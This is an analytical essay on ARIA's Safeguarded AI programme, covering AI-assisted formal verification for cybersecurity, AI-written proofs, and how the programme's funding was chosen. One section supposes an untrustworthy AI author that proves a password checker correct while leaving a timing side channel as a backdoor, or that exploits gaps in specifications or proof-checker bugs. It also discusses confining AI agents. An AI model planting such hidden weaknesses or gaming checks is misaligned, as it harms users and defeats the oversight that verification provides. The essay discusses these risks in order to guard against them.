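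The case for urgency came from AI systems that find security flaws. ARIA reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann noted that such systems help attackers and defenders about equally to find flaws, but that attackers can use a flaw until defenders distribute a repair to machines that may be old or impossible to switch off.

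Attackers also need only one way in. If a system has 100 entry points and each has an independent 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% each, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is insecure. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at every entry point it covers. ARIA therefore argued that defenders would have the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer.

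That definition leaves out attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with a supplier's products or measure a machine's physical behaviour. ARIA acknowledged that these are real dangers. It estimated that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that solving it would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. The trillion-pound figure is uncertain because it starts from an estimate of £5 trillion for 2020, which ARIA doubled to suggest £10 trillion for 2025, or roughly a tenth of the world's economic output.

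One of ARIA's example projects involves WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections, and separate software that decides which devices may connect to which. A blue team could prove that this separate software lets only authorised devices find and reach a company's machines, including after someone's permission changes. If an engineer reported a stolen laptop, for example, no machine would still accept it because of an old setting. The proof would assume that the company had identified its staff correctly, so it would not rule out a thief getting in by persuading the help desk to register a new laptop in the engineer's name.

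The teams work in eight-week sprints. They build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. ARIA chose short sprints because it expects AI systems to keep improving, which would make a target set in September too easy by the following spring. It estimated that a team would spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average sprint, more than the average theory team received for its first year.

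The red team has one week to attack several systems, while the red team in HACMS had six weeks for each version of the quadcopter. It may therefore miss flaws that an attacker with more time would find. To compensate, ARIA lets the red team inspect the blue teams' work while they are building, and expects it to use AI. The red team also attacks again every sprint, though often on a different target.

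ARIA owns none of the software, but teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that others can inspect them. If a team takes no steps to put its software into use within a year of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly. ARIA warned that proposals in which AI was not central were unlikely to win funding.

By the autumn ARIA was funding eight projects. It had planned for at most six building teams, so it exceeded that number even if one of the eight is the red team. The projects' targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A second round of applications closed on 31 October. In early December ARIA was still inviting proposals but had not yet set a date for the next round.

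ARIA also moved the programme to a different opportunity space. In June 2026 it was still in "Mathematics for Safe AI", which Dalrymple had defined in 2023. By the autumn it was in "Trust Everything, Everywhere", alongside Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme that builds tools for AI agents. The new space is about how people and machines can trust one another when AI makes it cheap to create things, a theme that Safeguarded AI fits well enough. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists 11 small projects in the space, including one on hidden markers that show where a manufactured part came from.

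### Did general AI models learn to prove things?

In November 2025 Dalrymple forecast what AI companies would achieve without ARIA's help, so a year of their results is a fair test of the forecast.

Others were making similar predictions. In December, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. AI would make proofs much less work to produce, and also more necessary, because few people would want to review all the code that AI systems wrote. Kleppmann was not worried about language models making things up, since the proof checker would reject any invalid proof.

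The early evidence was encouraging but uneven. In 2025, Tegmark reported that off-the-shelf models had success rates ranging from 82% in the language Dafny to 27% in Lean on a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. According to Ammann, in early 2026 developers of Lean used a general-purpose AI system with no special training in proofs to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, into Lean. They also proved that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original.

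That theorem is useful because it guarantees that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, uncorrupted. But a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too, without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't rule out a "zip bomb", a tiny file that expands until it fills the victim's disk.

A much larger result followed in August 2026, when Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, mathematicians had been working since 2024 on a multi-year project to put it into Lean. Claude took about 11 days, with dozens of agents working under one researcher. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has no gaps and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

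In October the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, completed the machine-checked proof in 24 days. They also found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, and neither needed a model of anything physical. The closest test of ARIA's new plan is therefore the work on real software that Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the same month. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases only after repairing bugs it had found.

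A typical result is a proof about a small test program that uses one of the libraries and is compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V. The proof shows that the program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even with a low limit, this covers far more inputs than testing could, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes.

The proofs still have important limits. The test programs do one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when several parts of a program change the same data at once. Other programs might also use the library in ways that the test programs do not. A limit on input size can also hide a bug. Bentley's binary search failed only on lists of about a billion entries or more, so a proof limited to lists of up to a million entries would have missed the bug.

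Anthropic compared this work with the verification of seL4, which it said took 20 person-years. ARIA puts the figure at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per working day. The estimates vary, probably because some include the general tools the seL4 team had to develop. The comparison shows how much work proofs used to take, but it is inexact because the seL4 proof establishes that the program does what its specification says, which is much more than showing that it never misuses memory.

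Dalrymple turned out to be right about proofs sooner than most people expected. General models can now produce them at a scale human experts could not match. There are still specialised systems, and one of them, Axiom's prover, ranked first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, with 264 solved. Developers choose whether to submit results, so the ranking may leave out strong general models. Private companies paid for the progress in both kinds of system, and an £18 million organisation that began work in early 2026 would have struggled to keep up with them.

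The forecast has not had a comparable test on the organisation's other jobs. None of these results shows that an AI system can write a trustworthy model of a power grid, or train a large controller and certify it. Those abilities are less urgent under the second thesis than under the first, because a blue team can start from an existing description of a processor or a network protocol. But ARIA says that processor descriptions are often hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and that people discover the ambiguities when two manufacturers interpret them differently.

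### Safe software from an AI system that may not be safe

A proof that a program never misuses memory is equally valid whether the program's author was a careful engineer, a careless one or an AI system trying to cause harm. ARIA relies on this when it says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". For the same reason, the proof is no evidence about the author. We learn about the libraries from Claude's 123 sets of proofs, but very little about how Claude will behave on other tasks.

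An untrustworthy author could also do damage without breaking the specification. Suppose an AI system writes a program that checks passwords, and correctly proves that it accepts the right password and rejects all others. The specification doesn't cover how long a check takes, so the program can compare the letters one by one and stop at the first mistake. It then takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, and an attacker who can measure the delay can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

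Human programmers have made this mistake many times by accident. A specification can forbid it, but only if somebody thinks of it first. An AI system that wanted to leave a way in could look for whatever the specification had missed, which would be even easier if people had also asked it to write the specification. Ammann's thesis recommends that AI systems help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them. That will probably catch many honest mistakes, but it brings back some of the need to trust AI that the proof checker was supposed to remove.

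The checker is another possible weakness. If it has a bug that lets it accept a false proof, an AI system searching through millions of possible proofs may well find that bug, even without intending to deceive. ARIA therefore included proof checkers among the software it wanted blue teams to verify.

ARIA's second thesis is that how much AI models can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Research on that question mostly uses the experimental methods that the programme was meant to provide an alternative to.

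Verified software can make a dangerous AI system safer in a more direct way, by confining it. A team could prove that an AI agent running inside a sealed part of a computer can't read other people's files or open a network connection that its operator hasn't allowed. The proof would hold however clever the agent was, as long as the hardware worked as described. The agent could still send messages through permitted connections, and the proof wouldn't establish whether people should do what those messages suggest.

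## What choosing by programme director does to unfashionable research

Most public research funders ask a panel of experts to score proposals and fund the highest-scoring ones. For Safeguarded AI, ARIA let one programme director choose, and outside reviewers could only advise. Researchers have studied both methods, though mostly in medicine and energy.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases and gave each of 142 medical researchers 15 of them, chosen at random, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

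To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues then worked out what share of the possible pairs of those terms had never appeared together in a published paper. After allowing for the topic, the applicant's publications and other features, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised the score, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals.

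Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but could not randomise how novel each proposal was, so they could not rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so this difference must come from the reviewers and not from the proposals. They think experts see more of the flaws in work they understand.

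A panel could have marked Dalrymple's plan down because machine-learning researchers would have found the mathematics strange and verification specialists would have noticed its weak steps. Hatfield-Dodds, who liked formal verification and knew how it goes wrong, was one of the plan's most specific critics.

Reviewers also seem to pay more attention to what could go wrong than to what could go right. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock assessments of proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses described. A proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did. This would count against a plan with many uncertain steps, even if reviewers agreed success would be worth billions.

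Other researchers doubt that reviewers are biased against novelty at all. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, differed from most earlier work in its conclusion. It suggests that case studies of peer review have concentrated on reviewers' mistakes and neglected cases where they recognised a new idea's value. But journal reviewers judge finished work, while a grant panel has to guess whether the work will succeed, so a novel idea probably fares worse with the panel.

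### When one person can overrule the scores

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a US agency modelled on DARPA. Its programme directors recommend which projects to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. But outside experts score every full proposal first, so researchers can work out what a panel would have chosen. Goldstein and Kearney did this for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024). Most proposals had two to four reviews, each with a score from 1 to 5.

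In a programme on batteries for electric cars, for example, the director funded 9 of 74 proposals. A panel that followed the scores would have funded the nine with the highest average scores. Goldstein and Kearney call a project "promoted" if the director funded it even though its score was too low to make that cutoff. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been closer to 69%, so they gave the scores some weight but often overruled them.

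Directors were much more willing to fund a proposal when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, and the lowest score made almost no difference. A proposal that three reviewers score 5, 3 and 1 has the same average as one that gets 3, 3 and 3, but Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that a director was about 27 percentage points more likely to fund the first.

Promoted projects did about as well as the others in their first few years, judged by publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. That is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. They are compatible with promoted projects being anything from about 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. Projects that directors funded despite an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to one, so those low scores may have been justified.

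Nobody can observe what the rejected high scorers would have achieved. The similar results could mean that directors picked the best of the low-scoring proposals, or that the scores are poor predictors of how a project will turn out. Goldstein and Kearney also point out that ARPA-E exists to transform the energy system, which would take decades.

It is less clear that directors help novel work in particular. In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue that directors' discretion counteracts reviewers' bias against novelty. They assume that reviewers disagree more about novel proposals, but Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest. If that holds elsewhere, directors who look for one enthusiastic reviewer will find controversial proposals, but may miss novel ones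 that every reviewer marks down a little.

ARPA-E's directors also limit their losses by changing or stopping projects. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), they rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. Only 7% of the ratings were red, meaning the project had missed a major milestone and might not recover. All but three of the projects that ARPA-E ended early were rated red when they ended. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, found that staff often revised projects, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong.

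This makes it safer to fund a doubtful proposal, but only if the director can see when it has failed. A battery that costs three times its target has clearly missed it. But if a mathematician has not proved a theorem after a year, the proof may be a month away or the theorem may be false, and the director can't easily tell which.

Almost all of this evidence on directors comes from one agency, and Goldstein and Kearney did much of the analysis. ARIA could provide a second case, since specialists also gave opinions on its proposals. But its rules do not require it to publish those opinions or to report how often a director disagreed with them.

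### One champion or a majority

A made-up example shows why an agency with several free directors might fund an idea that a panel would almost never accept. Suppose that 5% of experts would champion the idea and the rest would reject it. If a funder picks five experts at random and requires a majority, at least three of them have to be champions. The probability of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

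or about 0.1%. Now suppose that an agency hires eight experts at random and lets each of them decide alone. The probability that at least one is a champion is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

or 34%, which is about 290 times as high.

Most of the difference comes from needing only one champion rather than from having eight people. If the five-person panel funded anything that a single member championed, the idea would pass 23% of the time. Some groups of private investors rely on champions, as does a Gates Foundation programme that Goldstein and Kearney mention. A funder can therefore give unpopular ideas a much better chance without abolishing its panels.

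The calculation assumes that experts judge the idea independently. Researchers with the same training tend to like the same ideas, which narrows the gap between the two systems. If all the experts always agreed, the idea's chance would be 5% under both.

The 34% is also only the chance that some director would be willing to back the idea. A director usually runs one programme and may like several ideas, so the chance that it gets funded is lower.

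Bad ideas benefit from the single-champion rule as much as good ones do. Suppose that only one in 50 ideas with this little support is good, and that directors cannot tell which. If all eight directors each build a programme on such an idea, the chance that at least one of the eight ideas is good is only 15%. If experts are twice as likely to champion a good idea as a bad one, the chance rises to 27%. An agency can accept such odds if one success makes up for many failures, but it needs directors with good judgement. The more freedom directors have, the more the agency's work depends on their talent, which Azoulay and colleagues call "the dark side of discretion".

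### Choosing the person

Dalrymple, one of the eight programme directors ARIA hired, had published his plan for mathematical guarantees nine months before the agency announced his appointment. ARIA therefore did much of the work of choosing which research to fund when it hired its directors, and the idea's chances depended on what a few people at the agency thought of it and of Dalrymple.

An agency can steer research through its choice of programme directors, without giving orders. Azoulay and colleagues say that ARPA-E might hire someone with experience in geology in the hope of getting a programme on geothermal energy. A researcher whose idea is as good as a director's, but who is less able to explain it to strangers or less interested in running a programme, may never have the idea considered.

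A director can make a field fashionable within the programme. Ten of the 22 theory projects were mainly category theory. A verification researcher who considered category theory a distraction would have had to convince Dalrymple, much as Dalrymple would have had to convince a panel of machine-learning researchers. A panel would at least have included more than one person who might be persuaded. Having a director choose benefited Vanessa Kosoy, because Dalrymple already knew and used her theory.

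Programme directors still need their superiors' approval. A DARPA programme manager needs approval from an office director and the head of the agency. At ARPA-E, new directors spend up to half of a three-year term developing a programme, then pitch it to the agency's leaders and their fellow directors. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's staff try to criticise these pitches bluntly without making it personal, and several former directors thought the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it.

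This kind of criticism could catch many of the errors a panel would. But it comes from experts in other subjects, who at ARIA in 2023 worked on climate, health and manufacturing, among other things. They could ask whether a plan made sense and what would follow if it worked. They were less likely to know whether infra-Bayesianism was the right theory of uncertainty, and hardly anyone outside ARIA knew either.

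The same freedom makes research easy to stop, because work that depends on one person's conviction can end when that person changes their mind, even for good reasons. Dalrymple, Ammann and Rowstron needed one conversation and a call to the chief executive to abandon an £18 million competition. In the interview ARIA published about the change, Dalrymple praised the agency for letting directors "steer into new directions before the picture is complete". A panel would have been much less likely to start the work, and would probably have taken longer to cancel it.

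### Short terms and visible results

Azoulay and colleagues argue that an agency like DARPA is a good choice when a technology already exists but few people have explored it, and some obstacle keeps private companies from developing it. The agency also needs a clear mission, with goals that staff can measure. ARPA-E's programme on storing electricity, for instance, required applicants to aim for a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model suits an attempt to revolutionise our understanding of the brain, because nobody can measure how much of it scientists understand. They also rule out basic research done without a practical use in mind.

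Safeguarded AI's machine-learning and applications areas had goals that staff could measure, such as controlling a grid better than existing software does. Its universal modelling language also had a practical purpose, but it is hard to say what would count as being halfway to achieving it. ARIA compares the language to Codd's relational model, which dates from 1970. The first commercial database to use SQL went on sale in 1979, several years after a typical director's term would have ended.

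Other funding models may suit such work better. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, chooses scientists and lets them change direction freely. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that its scientists publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants tie them to a defined project. A mathematician with ten years of such support would not need to convince a panel, a programme director or the director's successor.

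The National Academies found that 70% of ARPA-E's projects had changed director at least once. These projects were no more likely to end early or miss their milestones than those that kept the same director, and they were more likely to file for a patent. However, ARPA-E's projects had agreed targets that a new director could take over, and no comparable study covers a director who rewrites the whole programme's thesis.

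Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning area, the largest cut, before Ammann took over, so the handover does not explain it. Ammann already knew the programme well and kept the tooling teams' contracts, so the programme had more continuity than it would have had under an outsider. A director new to it might have asked why a cybersecurity programme needed so much category theory.

Ammann is open in the thesis about the need for visible results. ARIA defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points during the programme's lifetime", and expects the applications, starting with cybersecurity, to provide the most measurable ones. It also hopes to change what people in AI safety, engineering, government and standards bodies believe is achievable. Although ARIA could fund the theory without these people's approval, changing their minds requires evidence that meets some of their standards.

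### Scrutiny from Parliament

Political scrutiny can push an agency back towards outside reviewers. According to the National Academies, DARPA avoids peer review because it fears that reviewers undervalue novel ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that ARPA-E collects reviews partly because clean energy is more politically vulnerable than defence. For years, ARPA-E also risked having its entire budget cut by Congress, so it set aside the full cost of each project at the start.

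Even DARPA has had to change what it funds. During the Vietnam War it moved away from long-term research, and under President Nixon, Congress required military research to relate directly to a specific military function. Between 2001 and 2008, a director who wanted to connect discoveries with military use relied more on deadlines that projects had to meet to survive. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half over that period, although its total budget stayed about the same.

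ARIA has more legal protection than either because ministers cannot dissolve it for ten years, but they still control its grants. The National Audit Office audits its accounts, and committees in both Houses of Parliament have questioned its leaders. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Upcoming events* page lists a session with ARIA chair Matt Clifford and Ilan Gur in November 2024, and another with Kathleen Fisher scheduled for September 2026.

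On 3 September 2025, MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Clifford and Gur 73 questions, according to the transcript in *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). The committee had announced in *Committee to quiz ARIA outgoing CEO and Chair on early years* (2025) that it would examine ARIA's strategy, its approach to risk and failure, and how it measures success. The session was four weeks before the deadline for the £18 million machine-learning grant, which ARIA later cancelled. ARIA did not mention Parliament when it explained the cancellation.

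These are reasonable questions to ask a public body, and they do not require ARIA to justify each project. But they are easier to answer with some results than with others. MPs asking how ARIA measures success can appreciate an uncrewed helicopter that hackers failed to take over much more easily than a theorem about joining Lyapunov functions. Fisher has run a programme that produced a result like the helicopter, so ARIA's leaders know how persuasive such results are.

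In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked what proportion of ARIA's money went to companies outside the UK and how the country would benefit. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that more than 80% of the funding goes to UK-based teams, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026). Pressure to spend at home is a particular problem for unfashionable subjects because they have so few experts. A funder of mainstream machine learning can find plenty of good teams in Britain, but if only three people in the world fully understand a theory, its funder has to go wherever they live.

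### What other funders would have paid for

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million and listed 21 research areas. Most called for experiments on language models, such as testing whether a model can hide its reasoning or whether attackers can defeat its safeguards.

The call did include some theory. Applicants could propose ways to estimate how often a model would misbehave in very rare situations by analysing its internal workings, without waiting for a failure. They could also study why training leads a neural network to one solution when many others fit the data equally well. Both subjects are mathematical, but they concern the kind of neural networks companies already build.

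The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, gave theory a larger place in its Alignment Project, a £15 million fund launched in July 2025 with ARIA among its partners. The fund invited work in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory as well as experiments. One approach the institute favours is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Complexity theorists can try to prove when the honest side will win, even if the judge could not have solved the problem alone.

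Both funders were therefore willing to fund proofs, provided they helped people understand, train or supervise AI models. Kosoy's work on learning might have qualified for the Alignment Project. A mathematician designing a language to describe both epidemics and power grids would have had a much weaker case, because such a language is only distantly related to any existing AI model.

That mathematician could still have applied to an ordinary science funder. Category theory and program verification are established fields in mathematics and computer science, and most of the theorists ARIA chose already worked at universities. Their subjects were unfashionable mainly as ways of making AI safe. A panel of theoretical computer scientists might have funded several of the 22 projects individually, but it would have had no particular reason to fund them together or to ask whether they could help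 control an AI system. Dalrymple's freedom to choose mattered most in bringing the projects together for that purpose.

### Updating or drifting

One can read the changes of 2025 and 2026 as an honest response to progress in AI, or as a gradual return to what engineers and investors already valued.

The cancellation of the machine-learning area fits the first explanation better. Dalrymple based the decision on a specific forecast about general models, which the next year's results supported for proofs. A director drifting towards fashionable research would also be unlikely to cancel the part of the programme closest to mainstream machine learning while continuing to fund category theorists.

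The turn to cybersecurity is harder to explain by AI progress alone. Better proof-finding systems make it easier to prove things about power grids as well as software. If general models were going to produce the proofs, the world models for physical systems were arguably the part of the programme that most needed ARIA's money.

In 2024 ARIA had also chosen to leave verified software to others, and by 2026 the case for doing so was stronger. Private money for AI-assisted verification was growing, and Anthropic and Theorem worked on software libraries without a grant from ARIA. ARIA's own test is whether work would happen without it, and by that test the case for funding verified software is now weaker than the case for funding the physical systems ARIA chose first.

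ARIA has a reasonable answer. AI systems had become much better at finding flaws, which made secure software more urgent than in 2024. Companies also underinvest in security because other people bear much of the cost of an attack. The blue teams have to publish their specifications and proofs and let a red team attack the results, which a private company might prefer not to do. Some of the blue teams' targets are harder than showing that a small test program never misuses memory.

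Investors probably did not suggest the new direction. Dalrymple proposed the verified firewall before most of 2026's progress in AI-assisted verification. But the firewall also promised quick results and had a successful precedent in HACMS, and a review panel would have liked both. Dalrymple and Ammann may have chosen it entirely on its merits. Even so, the programme's newest money goes to work that a panel of security engineers could judge and might well have funded. The theoretical work, which such a panel would have struggled to assess, depends on ARIA's earlier commitments.
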